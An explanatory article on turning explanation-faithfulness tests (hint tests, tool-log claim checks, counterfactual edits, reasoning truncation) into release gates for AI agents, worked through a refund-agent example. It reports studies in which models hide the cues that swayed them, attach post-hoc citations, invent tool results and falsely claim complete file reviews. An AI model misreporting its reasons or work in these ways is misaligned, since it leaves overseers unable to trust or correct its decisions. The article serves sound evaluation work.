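# Explanation Faithfulness Checks as Release Gates for AI Agents

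## What a release gate is and what a faithful explanation is

An AI agent is a system, usually a language model with access to software tools, that carries out a task in several steps and acts on what the tools return. Many agents also give reasons for their decisions, and people use those reasons to judge whether to accept a decision. A release gate is an automated check that a new version must pass before it ships to users. Software teams have long used such gates to catch broken code. A faithfulness gate would hold back a version of an agent whose explanations no longer accurately describe what drives its decisions.

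For example, an agent might handle refund requests for an online shop. It reads the customer's message, looks up the order and the refund policy, approves or refuses the refund, and states a reason. Small refunds go out immediately. For large ones, a staff member reads the reason before approving or stopping the payment.

### From a change to a release

Software reaches its users through a deployment pipeline, a chain of automated steps that starts when a developer saves a change. In the pipeline that Continuous Delivery's *Patterns* describes, every change triggers a build and a first round of quick tests, which should take only a few minutes. If these tests fail, the team fixes the fault before anyone adds more work. If they pass, slower and broader tests follow, and a version that passes them all is ready for release on demand.

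The quick tests are mostly unit tests. A unit test checks one small piece of code, often a single function. For example, it might test whether the date check returns "too late" for an order from 31 days ago when the limit is 30 days. According to Google's book on software engineering, engineers tolerate thousands of unit tests a day because they run fast, they give the same result each time on the same code, and a good one fails only when there is a real bug with a clear cause. A regression test checks that something that used to work still works. A unit test that stays in the suite and runs again on every change is also a regression test.

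Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates an agent's regression tests from its capability tests. An agent should pass nearly all of its regression tests. Capability tests start with a low pass rate and give the team something to improve. They can move into the regression suite once the agent passes them reliably.

Much of what determines an agent's behavior is outside ordinary code. A team can rewrite the prompt (the agent's standing instructions), swap the model, add a tool, or change retrieval, the step that fetches documents such as the refund policy. Any of these changes can alter every decision the agent makes, so each has to trigger the tests, as a code change would. But the tests can detect only the problems they measure. In April 2026, after weeks of internal testing found no regression, Anthropic added a line capping message length to the prompt of Claude Code,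 its programming agent. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and the company withdrew the line four days after shipping it. A suite that scores only task completion could miss a drop in faithfulness in the same way.

A check blocks a change if the change cannot go further until the check passes. On GitHub, the code-hosting service, a team can mark a test as a required status check. Until it passes, nobody can merge the change, which means adding it to the shared copy of the code from which releases are made. In an example from Anthropic's *Continuous evals in CI*, someone trims an agent's instruction file and removes a line telling the agent not to log whole responses. The agent then logs a customer's name and phone number in a test run, one of five checks fails, and the change is not merged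 until the line is restored. However, GitHub's *About protected branches* explains that the rule does not bind administrators by default, and that a skipped check counts as a pass.

### The reasons an agent gives

An agent can write its reasons before it decides, which researchers call a chain of thought, or afterwards, which they call a post-hoc explanation. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) distinguishes the two only by this order. The refund agent might work through the policy in writing and then approve the refund, or approve it first and then fill in the reason field. Text written after a decision cannot have caused it, though it may still report the cause correctly.

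Agents are harder to explain because they take many steps. Staff may want to know why the agent looked up one order and not another, or why it gave up on a plan, as well as why it refused. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Features to Actions* that an agent's reasoning is self-reported and can differ from what caused its behavior. They recommend comparing the reasoning with the logs to find gaps between what the agent said and what it did. This is worth doing, but logs show only what happened. An agent that looked up the refund policy and then decided on other grounds can leave the same log as one that followed the policy.

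Sometimes an agent has lost its original reasons. In March 2026, Anthropic shipped a bug that kept deleting Claude Code's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for over an hour. The agent continued working with a shrinking record of why it had made its earlier choices, so any reason it gave for them was presumably a reconstruction. The change that introduced the bug had passed code review, unit tests and end-to-end tests.

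### Faithful, plausible, correct

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reports what actually led to the decision. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. In their example, a judge reads a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with the reasons given for it, and assumes those reasons are what led to the prediction. If the reasons are convincing but unfaithful, the judge is worse off than with no reasons.

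Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot rate faithfulness by reading explanations, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Readers rate plausibility instead, and a second language model that sees only the text presumably does the same. Comparing the agent's reasons with a human-written answer key does not measure faithfulness either, because the key records what a person thinks the agent should have considered. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) adds that the way developers train language models favors plausible explanations over faithful ones, so models already do well on plausibility, which is also easier to measure.

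An explanation can be faithful whether or not the decision is correct. The refund agent can misreport its reasons for a right decision or accurately report its reasons for a wrong one. Accurate reasons for a bad decision are useful because they let staff see that it is bad.

### One word, two measurements

A month after Jacovi and Goldberg's paper appeared, *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) used "unfaithful" to describe machine-written summaries with content that the source document does not support. Both meanings are still in use, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines them side by side. A clearer name for support by a document is groundedness, which is also different from truth. *FaithBench* (2024), a test set for summaries, gives the example of a passage that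 says water has a smell. A summary of that passage that calls water odorless is true but ungrounded.

Industry took up the groundedness meaning and kept the word faithfulness. Ragas' *Faithfulness*, the documentation of a widely used evaluation toolkit, defines the score this way:

faithfulness score = claims in the response that the retrieved context supports ÷ all claims in the response

A release gate with "faithfulness" in its name today most likely measures groundedness, meaning whether the provided context supports the output. AWS's *Use metrics to understand model performance* describes a built-in "Faithfulness" metric that looks for information not found in the prompt. Databricks' *RAGAS scorers* lists "Faithfulness" and "ResponseGroundedness" separately but describes them almost identically, and Langfuse's *How to evaluate RAG faithfulness with LLM-as-a-judge* treats the two words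 as synonyms. The monitoring company Dynatrace suggests a gate that replays 500 support questions and blocks the release if faithfulness, again meaning support by the provided context, drops below a threshold.

This confusion also appears in official reference works. The faithfulness entry in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* gives the same formula as Ragas, but recommends it for measuring whether explanations reflect the true factors behind a model's outputs, which the formula does not measure. A team that followed this recommendation would have a gate that checks for invented facts but not for misreported reasons.

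Two decisions by the refund agent show how much the measurements can differ. In the first, a customer requests a refund for a cracked kettle. The agent approves it and writes: "The kettle arrived 12 days ago, the photo shows a crack, and the policy covers damage within 30 days." The order record, the photo and the policy support all three claims, so the Ragas score is 1.0. But the customer's file also contains a note marking them as a long-standing customer, a factor the policy does not mention. The agent refuses the same request when the note is removed, so the note changed the decision, but the explanation omits it.

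In the second case, the agent refuses a refund on headphones and writes, "The box has been opened, and opened audio goods cannot be returned." The return form confirms that the box was opened, but the shop's policy has no rule about opened goods. The model learned that rule from other shops during training. One of the two claims is supported, so the explanation scores 0.5. Yet it gives the real cause of the refusal, since the agent approves the same request when the box is sealed. With the threshold of 0.7 in Dynatrace's sample configuration, the kettle answer passes and the headphones answer fails. A member of staff who reads the headphones answer can spot the invented rule and overrule it, but nothing in the kettle answer would alert them to a problem.

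Researchers have measured this kind of misreporting most directly in citations. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful only if the document supports the statement and also had a causal effect on it. (Support is part of the definition for citations but not for the reasons behind a decision, as the headphones example shows.) They found that up to 57% of citations did not meet the causal requirement, apparently because the model had answered from memory and then attached a supporting document.

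Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with a small open model and tighter controls. Asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model answered correctly and cited an article on Heath Ledger. The researchers then pasted four words of the model's answer into the plot summary of a Batman television episode and asked again. The answer stayed the same, but the citation moved to the television episode, even though the Ledger article was still there. Between 9% and 15% of citations moved this way on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and about 3% did on a fourth set drawn from the web. These figures are not directly comparable with the 57%, because the earlier study used a much larger model and counted only reruns in which the planted words came back. A citation that moves is a poor guide to where the answer came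 from, but the model may still have read the Ledger article.

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three agents that other groups had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. None cited detectably more faithfully than the original model, though the study could only detect differences of about seven percentage points or more. A release gate that checks whether answers are correct therefore can't replace one that checks whether explanations are faithful.

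### Who relies on what

The word "reliance" has two senses here, one about the agent and one about its readers. Real reliance means that the agent's decision depends on the reasons it states. How a tester can check this depends on whether the agent wrote those reasons before or after deciding. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) reserves the term "causal faithfulness" for cases where the decision depends on the written reasoning itself, which requires that the reasoning came first. A tester can edit a chain of thought and see whether the decision changes, but if the agent wrote its reason afterwards, the tester can only change the facts the reason names, for instance by sealing the box of headphones.

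User reliance is how far people act on the agent's explanations, and whether they are right to. Staff over-rely when they follow a wrong decision and under-rely when they overrule a right one. *Show me the evidence* (2026) distinguishes reliance, which is behavior, from trust, which is the willingness to depend on a system. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) notes that an explanation that misrepresents the decision can lead people to over-rely or under-rely.

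Explanations seem to help people accept correct AI advice without helping them reject wrong advice. In an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of correct advice that participants followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. Participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Earlier research cited in *Adjust for Trust* (2025) suggests this is because people tend to believe a plausible written explanation without examining it closely. The staff who approve large refunds are therefore a weak safeguard against an agent misreporting its reason.

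An explanation that helps users make better decisions is not necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would find the highlighted words more convincing than the punctuation and so make better decisions, although neither reflects how the model decided.

### A score for the refund agent

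An explanation is always simpler than the process it describes, so it misleads on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore asked researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness instead of treating it as a yes-or-no property. For a release gate, that means measuring how often explanations are faithful over many cases.

The refund team gets its rate from a hint test, which plants a cue in the input, such as the note about a long-standing customer, and records whether an agent swayed by the cue acknowledges it. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) summarizes experiments in which models used hints but seldom mentioned them. The team excludes the many refund requests that get the same decision with or without the cue, because they have no influence to acknowledge. That leaves 200 influenced cases in its test suite, in which the cue changed the decision. The current release acknowledges the cue in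 160 of them, an acknowledgement rate of 80%.

That figure is an incomplete proxy for faithfulness. Every test relies on a proxy because nobody can observe the decision process directly, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on the subject, describes the validity of these proxies as an open problem. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests do not suit the explanations language models give of themselves, partly because the same model can give a different answer, and a different explanation, to the same input. A unit test on a date function avoids both problems because it checks the output directly and the function returns the same output for the same input.

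The rate is also far below the near-perfect score that Anthropic expects of a regression suite. A gate requiring a perfect score would block every version of the refund agent, including the one now in service, so a realistic gate would require a new version to score at least 160 out of 200. In the other 40 cases, the cue changed the decision but the stated reason did not mention it.

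## How machine-learning teams test for regressions before release

Before release, many machine-learning teams already run a new version on a set of test cases, compare its scores with those of the version in service, and hold it back if it does worse. A faithfulness gate would add another check to this process. Whether a faithfulness score should also be able to stop a release depends on what makes the existing tests good enough to do so.

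### Comparing a new model with the old one

Breck, Cai and colleagues, in *The ML Test Score* (2017), listed 28 tests and monitoring practices based on their experience at Google. One is a release gate, an automated system that inspects each newly trained model and approves or rejects it before it handles real traffic. They recommend a tight limit on the change in score from the previous version, to catch sudden drops, and a looser limit on the score itself, to catch slow decline. A team needs both limits. If each release of the refund agent could lose three acknowledgements out of 200, ten releases could take the agent from 160 to 130 without any of them failing the comparison with the previous version.

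The rubric also recommends separate limits for important groups of cases, because overall accuracy can rise by 1% while accuracy for one country falls by 50%. When Breck and colleagues interviewed 36 Google teams, one team realized that it could not detect bad predictions confined to a single country.

In 2020, the CheckList method applied behavioral testing to language models. A behavioral test checks a model's outputs, without examining its internals, on inputs chosen to exercise a particular behavior. A single accuracy figure can hide how well the model performs on that behavior. The hint test is a behavioral test.

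A better average can also hide individual cases that used to work. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, call these cases negative flips and measure them as follows:

negative flip rate = cases the old version got right and the new one gets wrong ÷ all cases

Researchers compared two image classifiers that differed only in the random values from which training started. Both were right 78.3% of the time, but they differed on 10.4% of the images. If half of those differences are negative flips, meaning images the old model classified correctly and the new one gets wrong, replacing one model with the other breaks 5.2% of cases while average accuracy stays the same. In another experiment, they trained the new model to stay close to the old one, especially on images the old one had classified correctly. Negative flips fell from 6.4% to about 2.4%, with almost no change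 in overall error. A team that rents its model from a provider can't train it this way.

Updating a language model can also make it fail cases that the older version handled correctly. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive versions of small open models. On one set of programming problems, each new version failed between 10 and 17 of the 43 to 125 problems that the older version had solved. On a general knowledge test, Qwen 2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, while its successor chose the howler monkey. The models always picked their most likely next word, so random sampling did not cause these regressions. No single warning sign predicted them across all tasks and updates, so teams have to rerun the cases to find them.

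Suppose the old and new versions of a refund agent both acknowledge the cue in 160 of 200 cases. The new version may have stopped acknowledging it in 20 cases and started in 20 others, and a gate that compares totals would pass it. But if the 20 lost cases are all large refunds, the staff who read the agent's reasons before payment are worse off.

### The process in 2025 and 2026

Recent engineering guides broadly agree on the steps, although most come from companies that sell related products. Langfuse's *LLM regression testing* explains how to build a gate with the company's own platform. AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP01 Design multi-layered testing frameworks* recommends evaluation services that AWS sells. Red Hat, which published a guide to behavioral tests for agents in July 2026, sells a platform for running AI systems.

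The team starts with a fixed set of test cases and records its version so that later runs can use the same cases. Langfuse advises taking cases from production, making every incident a permanent test, and asking experts to correct real outputs. In Red Hat's sample file, each case lists a query, the tools the agent should call and the words its answer should contain. For the query "Hello", the agent should call no tools, so a version that searches the web is broken even if all its code works.

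This step is harder with a hint test because the set of influenced cases can change with each new version, even if the team keeps the requests and cues fixed. If the note about a long-standing customer sways a new version less often, there may be only 150 influenced cases, and acknowledging the note in 120 of them still gives 80%. The rate is the same, but it now covers a different set of cases, and fewer customers are getting refunds because of the note.

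Next, the team runs the cases whenever something changes. AWS recommends running the full suite on every saved change. Red Hat runs only unit tests that often. It runs behavioral tests nightly because they are slow and every run incurs model costs. A team can also run a subset of the cases. *Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of choosing tasks without running the agent first. One method sorts tasks into categories, for instance by project and length, and takes one from each category in turn. With GPT 5.2 Codex, running 100 of 500 programming tasks chosen this way cost $47 instead of $225, and the estimated success rate was within 0.8 percentage points of the true one. Choosing tasks that a language model judged difficult exposed nearly twice as many failures as choosing at random. That helps a team find bugs, but it would underestimate the success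 rate, so it doesn't suit a gate that requires a minimum rate.

Teams can make some agent tests fast and repeatable by replacing the model with canned responses. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) reports that this also helps teams find the cause of a fault faster, though its evidence is qualitative. But as Red Hat points out, such tests check the code around the model, not the model's decisions. They also can't check whether an explanation is faithful, because the canned response replaces the explanation the team wants to test.

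Code then scores whatever has a definite answer, such as which tools the agent called, and a judge scores replies that can be right in many wordings. Langfuse's sample script uses both. A code check looks for the expected text, and a judge gives a score called "faithfulness", which here means agreement with a reference answer.

A language model's accuracy in judging an agent's runs depends heavily on how much of each run it sees. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated refund desk and planted single faults in correct runs, such as a refund issued without the eligibility check. A small language model that read only the request and the final reply wrongly flagged 33 of 100 correct runs. When a fault left the reply unchanged, the model flagged the faulty run no more often than the correct one. When the same model was shown every step and told to check each one, it flagged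 all 200 of those faults and none of the 100 correct runs. It still missed most of the false promises planted in replies. Mohammadi also cautions that 100 correct runs are too few to certify a production gate, since the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%.

The team then compares the scores with a baseline. Langfuse suggests setting a threshold somewhat below the current score, for example 0.8 when the baseline is 0.88, to allow for normal variation. Its sample script checks only that fixed threshold, so a drop from 0.88 to 0.81 would pass. The platform can show two runs side by side, including the individual cases that got worse, but someone has to review them. Breck and colleagues recommend a tight comparison with the previous version, which would catch such a drop automatically.

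If a score misses its threshold, the test job fails. If the team has made that job a required check, nobody can merge the change. Guides differ on which scores should block a merge. AWS recommends that every layer of tests do so. Langfuse recommends blocking on code checks immediately but treating a judge's scores as warnings until they have held steady and false alarms have stopped. Langfuse's more cautious advice seems right for a new faithfulness check, which usually also depends on a judge.

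Some changes never go through a merge. Teams often store prompts outside the code, so Langfuse makes a new prompt live only after it clears the thresholds. A provider can also update a hosted model without the team changing anything, and only scheduled tests, such as Red Hat's nightly ones, would detect that.

A version that passes still reaches users gradually. In the shadow tests that AWS describes, the new version processes a copy of live requests, but users never see its responses. The refund team would have to disconnect the payment tool, or the shadow copy would issue real refunds. The team then runs what Breck and colleagues call a canary process, in which the new version handles a small share of traffic that grows as long as it behaves normally. The team keeps the old version ready in case it has to switch back. The deployment checklist in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo,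 Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) adds that the organization should decide in advance which decisions a person must review first.

Staged rollout is good at exposing crashes and wrong refunds, but staff could still miss misreported reasons that sound plausible. To catch these, the team could use shadow testing to run each live request a second time with the note removed, which amounts to a hint test on real cases.

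Many teams do much less than the guides recommend. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) examined 157 open-source agent projects and found conventional tests in 87.3% of them, but evaluations, benchmarks or adversarial tests in only 49.7%. Conventional tests can also leave much of the code unchecked. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) examined ten widely used agent systems and found that tests ran an average of 44% of the lines of code that handle the model's output, and caught about a third of the artificial faults planted there.

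*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that the teams in 15 of its 20 case studies had no benchmark set and relied on user feedback, monitoring and live comparisons between versions. *AlphaEval* (2026) surveyed 27 AI product companies, and 63% had low confidence that model updates improved their products. LangChain, which sells evaluation tools, reported in its *State of Agent Engineering* survey that 22.8% of organizations with agents in production do not evaluate them at all. For many teams, a faithfulness gate would therefore be their first gate on agent behavior.

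### What lets a unit test block a release

Developers let a failed unit test stop their work because they can trust the result and act on it. The team knows the right answer to the refund agent's date check in advance, and the test gives the same result on every run. It also takes almost no time or compute. A failure points to the date function, and the developer who broke it can repair it. Agent evaluations have these properties to a lesser degree, and faithfulness checks mostly fall further short.

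An agent evaluation has a known right answer when it checks something concrete, such as whether the agent refunded the correct amount. Open-ended replies are harder to evaluate because one request can have many acceptable answers, as Huo and colleagues note. Sometimes the right answer becomes clear only much later. *Measuring Agents in Production* gives the example of agents used in insurance, whose mistakes become apparent through financial losses or delayed approvals. In faithfulness checks, nobody has a full list of what drove a decision. A hint test provides a right answer only for the planted note, not for the rest of the request.

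Agents can act differently on identical requests, so Red Hat runs each query eight times and might require the agent to choose the right tools in 85% of the runs. A hint test has more sources of random variation, because the decision with the hint, the decision without it, the explanation and the judge's verdict can all vary. Suppose the agent approves a borderline refund 80% of the time, with or without the hint. The decisions from one run with the hint and one without it will still differ 32% of the time, and the tester will then wrongly conclude that the hint influenced the agent.

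Failures are harder to trace in an agent than in a function because an early mistake may not show until dozens of steps later. Huo and colleagues report that even the best models are only modestly accurate at finding the step responsible. Faults are easier to trace in short runs. At Mohammadi's simulated refund desk, where a correct run had six steps, the judge that checked each step identified the faulty step for 84% of the faults it detected. A failed hint test shows which cue the explanation left out, but not why. The cause could be a new prompt line asking for shorter replies, or a new model that reports its reasons differently. If a team tests one change at a time, it at least knows which change to undo.

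Cost is a bigger obstacle for hint tests than for most agent evaluations. The programming tasks that Asgari and colleagues priced cost 45 cents each. A hint test needs at least two runs per request, and only influenced cases, where the note changes the decision, count. If one case in four is influenced, finding 200 of them takes 800 requests and 1,600 runs, or $720 at 45 cents a run. A refund request should cost less than a programming task, but the team would still pay for eight runs per influenced case. It can't rerun only the cases where the note influenced the old version, because the note may influence the new version in others.

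Finally, someone must be able to fix the problem. Agent developers can edit prompts, tools and retrieval, but they can rarely change the model. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, 17 of the 20 case studies used proprietary models, and some teams kept old models running because newer ones broke their agents. How a model reports its reasons probably depends heavily on its training, so the refund team has few remedies. It can undo the change that lowered the score, or hide the note from the agent so that there is no influence to acknowledge. Instructing the agent to mention the note is easier, but that might raise the score without making any other explanation more accurate.

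| Property | Unit test | Ordinary agent evaluation | Hint test for faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known right answer | Yes | For tool calls and final results, but often not for open-ended replies | Only for the planted cue |
| Same result each time | Yes | No, though repeated runs help | No, and chance enters at more points |
| Failure points to its cause | Yes | Partly: the case, and sometimes the step | Partly: the omitted cue, but not why the agent omitted it |
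| Low cost | Yes | For small sets of cases | No: at least two runs per request, many of them uninformative |
| Author can fix it | Yes | Usually, unless the model is at fault | Sometimes, by undoing the change or hiding the cue |

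## Choosing a faithfulness check that a pipeline can run

The hint test is one of six checks that a team could build into a release gate. The least demanding check needs only the logs the pipeline already keeps. Others require running the agent hundreds of times on a single refund request, or rewriting its reasoning while it works. The checks also test different things, so an agent can pass one and fail another.

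### Comparing claims with the tool log

An agent's explanation often describes its own actions, as in "I checked the policy and your order." The pipeline records every tool call, so code can test these claims. The refund team has the agent list its actions, including which section of the policy it read, in a fixed format beside the written reason. For each listed action, the code searches the log for a matching call that returned a usable result.

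claim accuracy = claims about actions that the log supports ÷ all claims about actions

This check requires no extra runs of the agent and no access to the model. If the agent describes its actions only in free text, a language model first has to pick out the claims, which adds about one call per case.

Checking an agent's claims about its actions against the log is the faithfulness check most like a unit test. The log shows what the agent did, the code returns the same result every time it checks the same run, and a failure identifies the false claim. The agent may behave differently on its next run, but a false claim about an action is always a fault, so the team can require a score close to 100%.

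*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) applies a fixed rule of this kind. A run counts as fabricated if the log contains no tool output but the final answer asserts a result from a tool. The rule exempts refusals and statements of intent, so "I will check the policy" does not count as a false claim.

Such faults are common even in strong models. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents built on 12 models to review sets of files, all small enough for the model to read in full. Code used the tool outputs to identify which files each agent had opened, counting a file as opened if the agent had seen even one line that appeared in no other file. A language model then compared the agent's report with the list of unopened files. Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs, and the report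 was misleading in 80.4% of those runs. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

In 27.5% of the incomplete runs, the agent's report made no false claim but was misleading because it didn't mention the gap. A check that tests only the agent's claims would pass those reports. The refund team therefore also needs a list of the steps every decision requires, such as looking up the policy, and should fail any run that skips one without reporting it.

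Ordinary task scores will not reveal these faults. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) points out that most tests of tool use score an invented result the same as an honest report that the tool failed, because neither gives the right answer.

The log check can miss inventions when a tool returns incomplete data. According to *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), code can detect inventions that leave a trace in the tool outputs, but it misses most of those built on truncated data. If the policy tool returns only the first page, the refund agent can truthfully say that it read the policy and then apply a rule it guessed.

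A pass shows that the agent did what it says it did, not that the results influenced its decision. The explanation for the cracked kettle would pass, even though the agent's decision depended on the note about a long-standing customer.

### Planting a cue

The hint test can detect the influence of that note. Young (2026) gives a full protocol in *Lie to Me* and ran it on 12 open-weight models. The tester runs each question without a cue and then with one that favors a particular wrong answer. A case counts as influenced only if the answer changes to the one the cue favors. A judge then reads the reasoning in each influenced case and decides whether it openly relies on the cue.

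acknowledgement rate = influenced cases in which the explanation admits the cue's role ÷ all influenced cases

The rule about direction also applies to refunds. If the team adds a note that favors the customer and the agent switches from approving the refund to refusing it, the change is probably due to chance, and the team should not expect the agent's explanation to mention the note.

The test needs only the agent's inputs and outputs. Its main expense is the runs in which the cue makes no difference. Young needed fewer runs because he ran each question once without a cue and reused that answer for six different cues, so six tests took seven runs instead of twelve. His 41,832 runs produced 10,276 influenced cases from the five cues that added text, or about four runs per case. The refund team would need eight runs per case if it planted one cue per request and one request in four was influenced.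 Judging is cheap by comparison. One pass over all 10,276 cases with Claude Sonnet 4 cost $49, or about half a cent each.

Several of Young's cues adapt easily to a refund desk. He told models that a Stanford professor favored an answer, that the model itself had chosen it in an earlier conversation, or that a data tag marked it as correct. The refund team could add a supervisor's opinion, a claim that the agent approved the same request last week, or a field in the order record reading "expected outcome: approve".

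The choice of cues strongly affects the score. On average, models acknowledged the supposed earlier answer in 35.5% of influenced cases, but acknowledged a cue described as stolen from the answer key in 79.4%. If a gate pools several cues, its score could therefore rise simply because a new version is more easily swayed by the cues that agents tend to acknowledge. The team should calculate a separate rate for each cue.

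The check also needs a control, because any change to the input can alter an answer. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), adding the neutral phrase "Please answer this question:" changed between 1% and 4% of answers. Most cues changed many more. But one cue changed only 2.2% of a Gemini model's answers, compared with 1.4% for the neutral phrase, so many of those changes may have had nothing to do with the cue. The refund team could use an irrelevant note, such as "customer prefers email", as its control and drop any cue that changes decisions no more often than the note does.

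A pass means only that the agent's explanations usually mention the tested cues when those cues decide the outcome. The check would not detect an untested influence, such as a preference for customers who write politely.

### Editing the request

Pepa Atanasova and colleagues proposed a more general test in 2023. The tester inserts an ordinary word into the input, rather than a cue that recommends an answer. If the decision changes, the word mattered, and the new explanation should mention it.

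unfaithfulness = decision-changing insertions that the explanation omits ÷ all decision-changing insertions

Siegel and colleagues found two flaws in this score. An agent that repeats the entire input as its explanation gets a perfect score, because it never omits anything. The score also treats influence as all or nothing. An insertion that moves the probability of approval from 49% to 51% counts, but one that moves it from 1% to 49% does not.

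Their alternative uses the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible decision. They measure the effect of an insertion by the total variation distance (TVD) between the probabilities before and after it:

TVD = ½ × the sum, over all possible decisions, of |probability before − probability after|

With only two outcomes, the total variation distance (TVD) is the absolute change in the probability of approval. The faithfulness score is the correlation, over many insertions, between the TVD and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. It ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means that readers can't infer a word's influence from whether the explanation mentions it.

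Suppose the refund agent approves a borderline request for a kettle with 90% probability. Calling the kettle "used" cuts this to 40% and calling it "expensive" cuts it to 45%, while "small" and "blue" leave it at 85% and 89%. The correlation is 0.99 if the explanations mention only "used" and "expensive", but 0.01 if they mention only "used" and "blue". An agent that repeats the customer's whole message would mention all four words. It would get a perfect score on the original test, but its correlation here would be undefined because its mentions never vary.

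The two scores can rank the same explanations differently. Siegel and colleagues found that explanations from Llama 2 70B, the largest model they tested, omitted 24.1% of the words that changed its answer on multiple-choice questions about common sense, compared with 29.3% on a task about whether one sentence follows from another. The common-sense explanations were therefore better by the original score, but their correlation was lower, at 0.08 against 0.41, because they repeated much of the question whether or not those words affected the answer.

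Siegel and colleagues tried 80 insertions per example and kept the 16 that a language model judged most sensible, which means 17 runs per example, including the original. They also needed the model's probabilities, which is a problem for agents that reason before answering. Once an agent has written its reasons for approving, the probability of the word "approve" will usually be close to 100%, however likely the agent was to reach those reasons. The refund team would do better to run each version of the request many times and count approvals. With 20 runs per version, one request would take 340 runs.

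A good score shows that the agent's explanations mention influential details more often than irrelevant ones. But Siegel and colleagues only checked whether the word appeared, so an explanation that said "the kettle was used, which made no difference" would count as mentioning the kettle.

### Comparing what mattered with what the agent cited

A refund decision depends on facts such as the delivery date, which are awkward to describe with single words. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) uses whole concepts instead. A second language model lists the concepts in a request and writes new versions of it, each with one concept removed or changed. The tester runs every version many times and calculates two numbers for each concept.

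causal effect = how far the distribution of answers moves when the concept changes, averaged over the changes tried

explanation-implied effect = the share of explanations, over the original and changed versions, that name the concept as a reason

faithfulness = the correlation between these two numbers across the concepts in the request

Kullback-Leibler divergence measures the movement. It is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. If the refund agent approves 90% of the time with the customer note and 50% without it, the note has an effect of 0.51. If none of the explanations mention the note, its implied effect is 0.

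In one of Matton and colleagues' cases, a medical exam question asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose a long-term treatment for a 19-year-old woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice and then refused fluids and hospital meals. The most influential concept was her mental status on arrival, with an effect of 0.32, but the model's explanations never mentioned it. They almost always cited her vital signs and her refusal of further treatment, whose effects were only 0.07 and 0.10, so a doctor relying on them would have checked facts that had little effect on the model's choice.

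This level of detail is the method's main advantage for a team that has to fix something. It also shows when a model with a better score has a worse problem. On questions designed to expose social bias, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75 and GPT-4o scored 0.56. But GPT-3.5's explanations more often hid a bias for or against a group, while GPT-4o's more often hid that safety training had made the model unwilling to choose. Matton and colleagues note that hiding a social bias may do more harm.

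The method works on a rented model because it needs only sampled answers, but it needs many. Matton and colleagues collected 50 responses to each version of 30 questions. If a refund request has six concepts and the team removes each in turn, there are seven versions including the original, which takes 350 runs per request, or 10,500 for 30 requests. A language model must also read every explanation. The researchers used a statistical model to pool information across questions and get more out of these samples, but the results were still imprecise. On the medical questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.30, with a 90% interval from 0.01 to 0.59. A release gate with that much uncertainty would miss most regressions.

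The method also assumes that the tester can edit one concept without affecting the others, and Matton and colleagues acknowledge that it sometimes fails when concepts are correlated. For example, removing the price from a refund request may not remove its influence if the message still calls the item a luxury watch.

### Altering the reasoning and rerunning

To check directly whether an agent relies on the reasons it writes before deciding, a tester can change those reasons. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tests four ways of altering a model's reasoning.

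| Alteration | What the tester does | What the result can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Cuts the reasoning off after each sentence and asks for the answer | That the model had settled on its answer before it finished reasoning |
| Inserted mistake | Replaces a sentence with a wrong one, lets the model continue, and asks for the answer | That the model ignores what it has written |
| Paraphrase | Has another model reword the beginning, then lets the original model continue | That the exact wording carries hidden information |
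| Filler | Replaces the reasoning with rows of dots | That extra computation, and not the content, produces the answer |

For truncation and inserted mistakes, they plotted how often the answer stayed the same against how much of the original reasoning remained. The score is the area over that curve:

reliance score = 1 − the average share of answers that stay the same

A score near 0 means that the answer hardly depended on the reasoning. On the truncation test, the 175-billion-parameter model scored 0.44 on algebra problems and 0.02 on easy science questions. The paraphrase and filler tests measured accuracy instead. Rewording the reasoning barely lowered accuracy, and filler dots did not raise it, so the benefit of reasoning did not seem to come from information hidden in the wording or from extra computation. Researchers still use all four tests, for instance in *The Reliance Hypothesis*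 (2026), which compares reasoning across languages.

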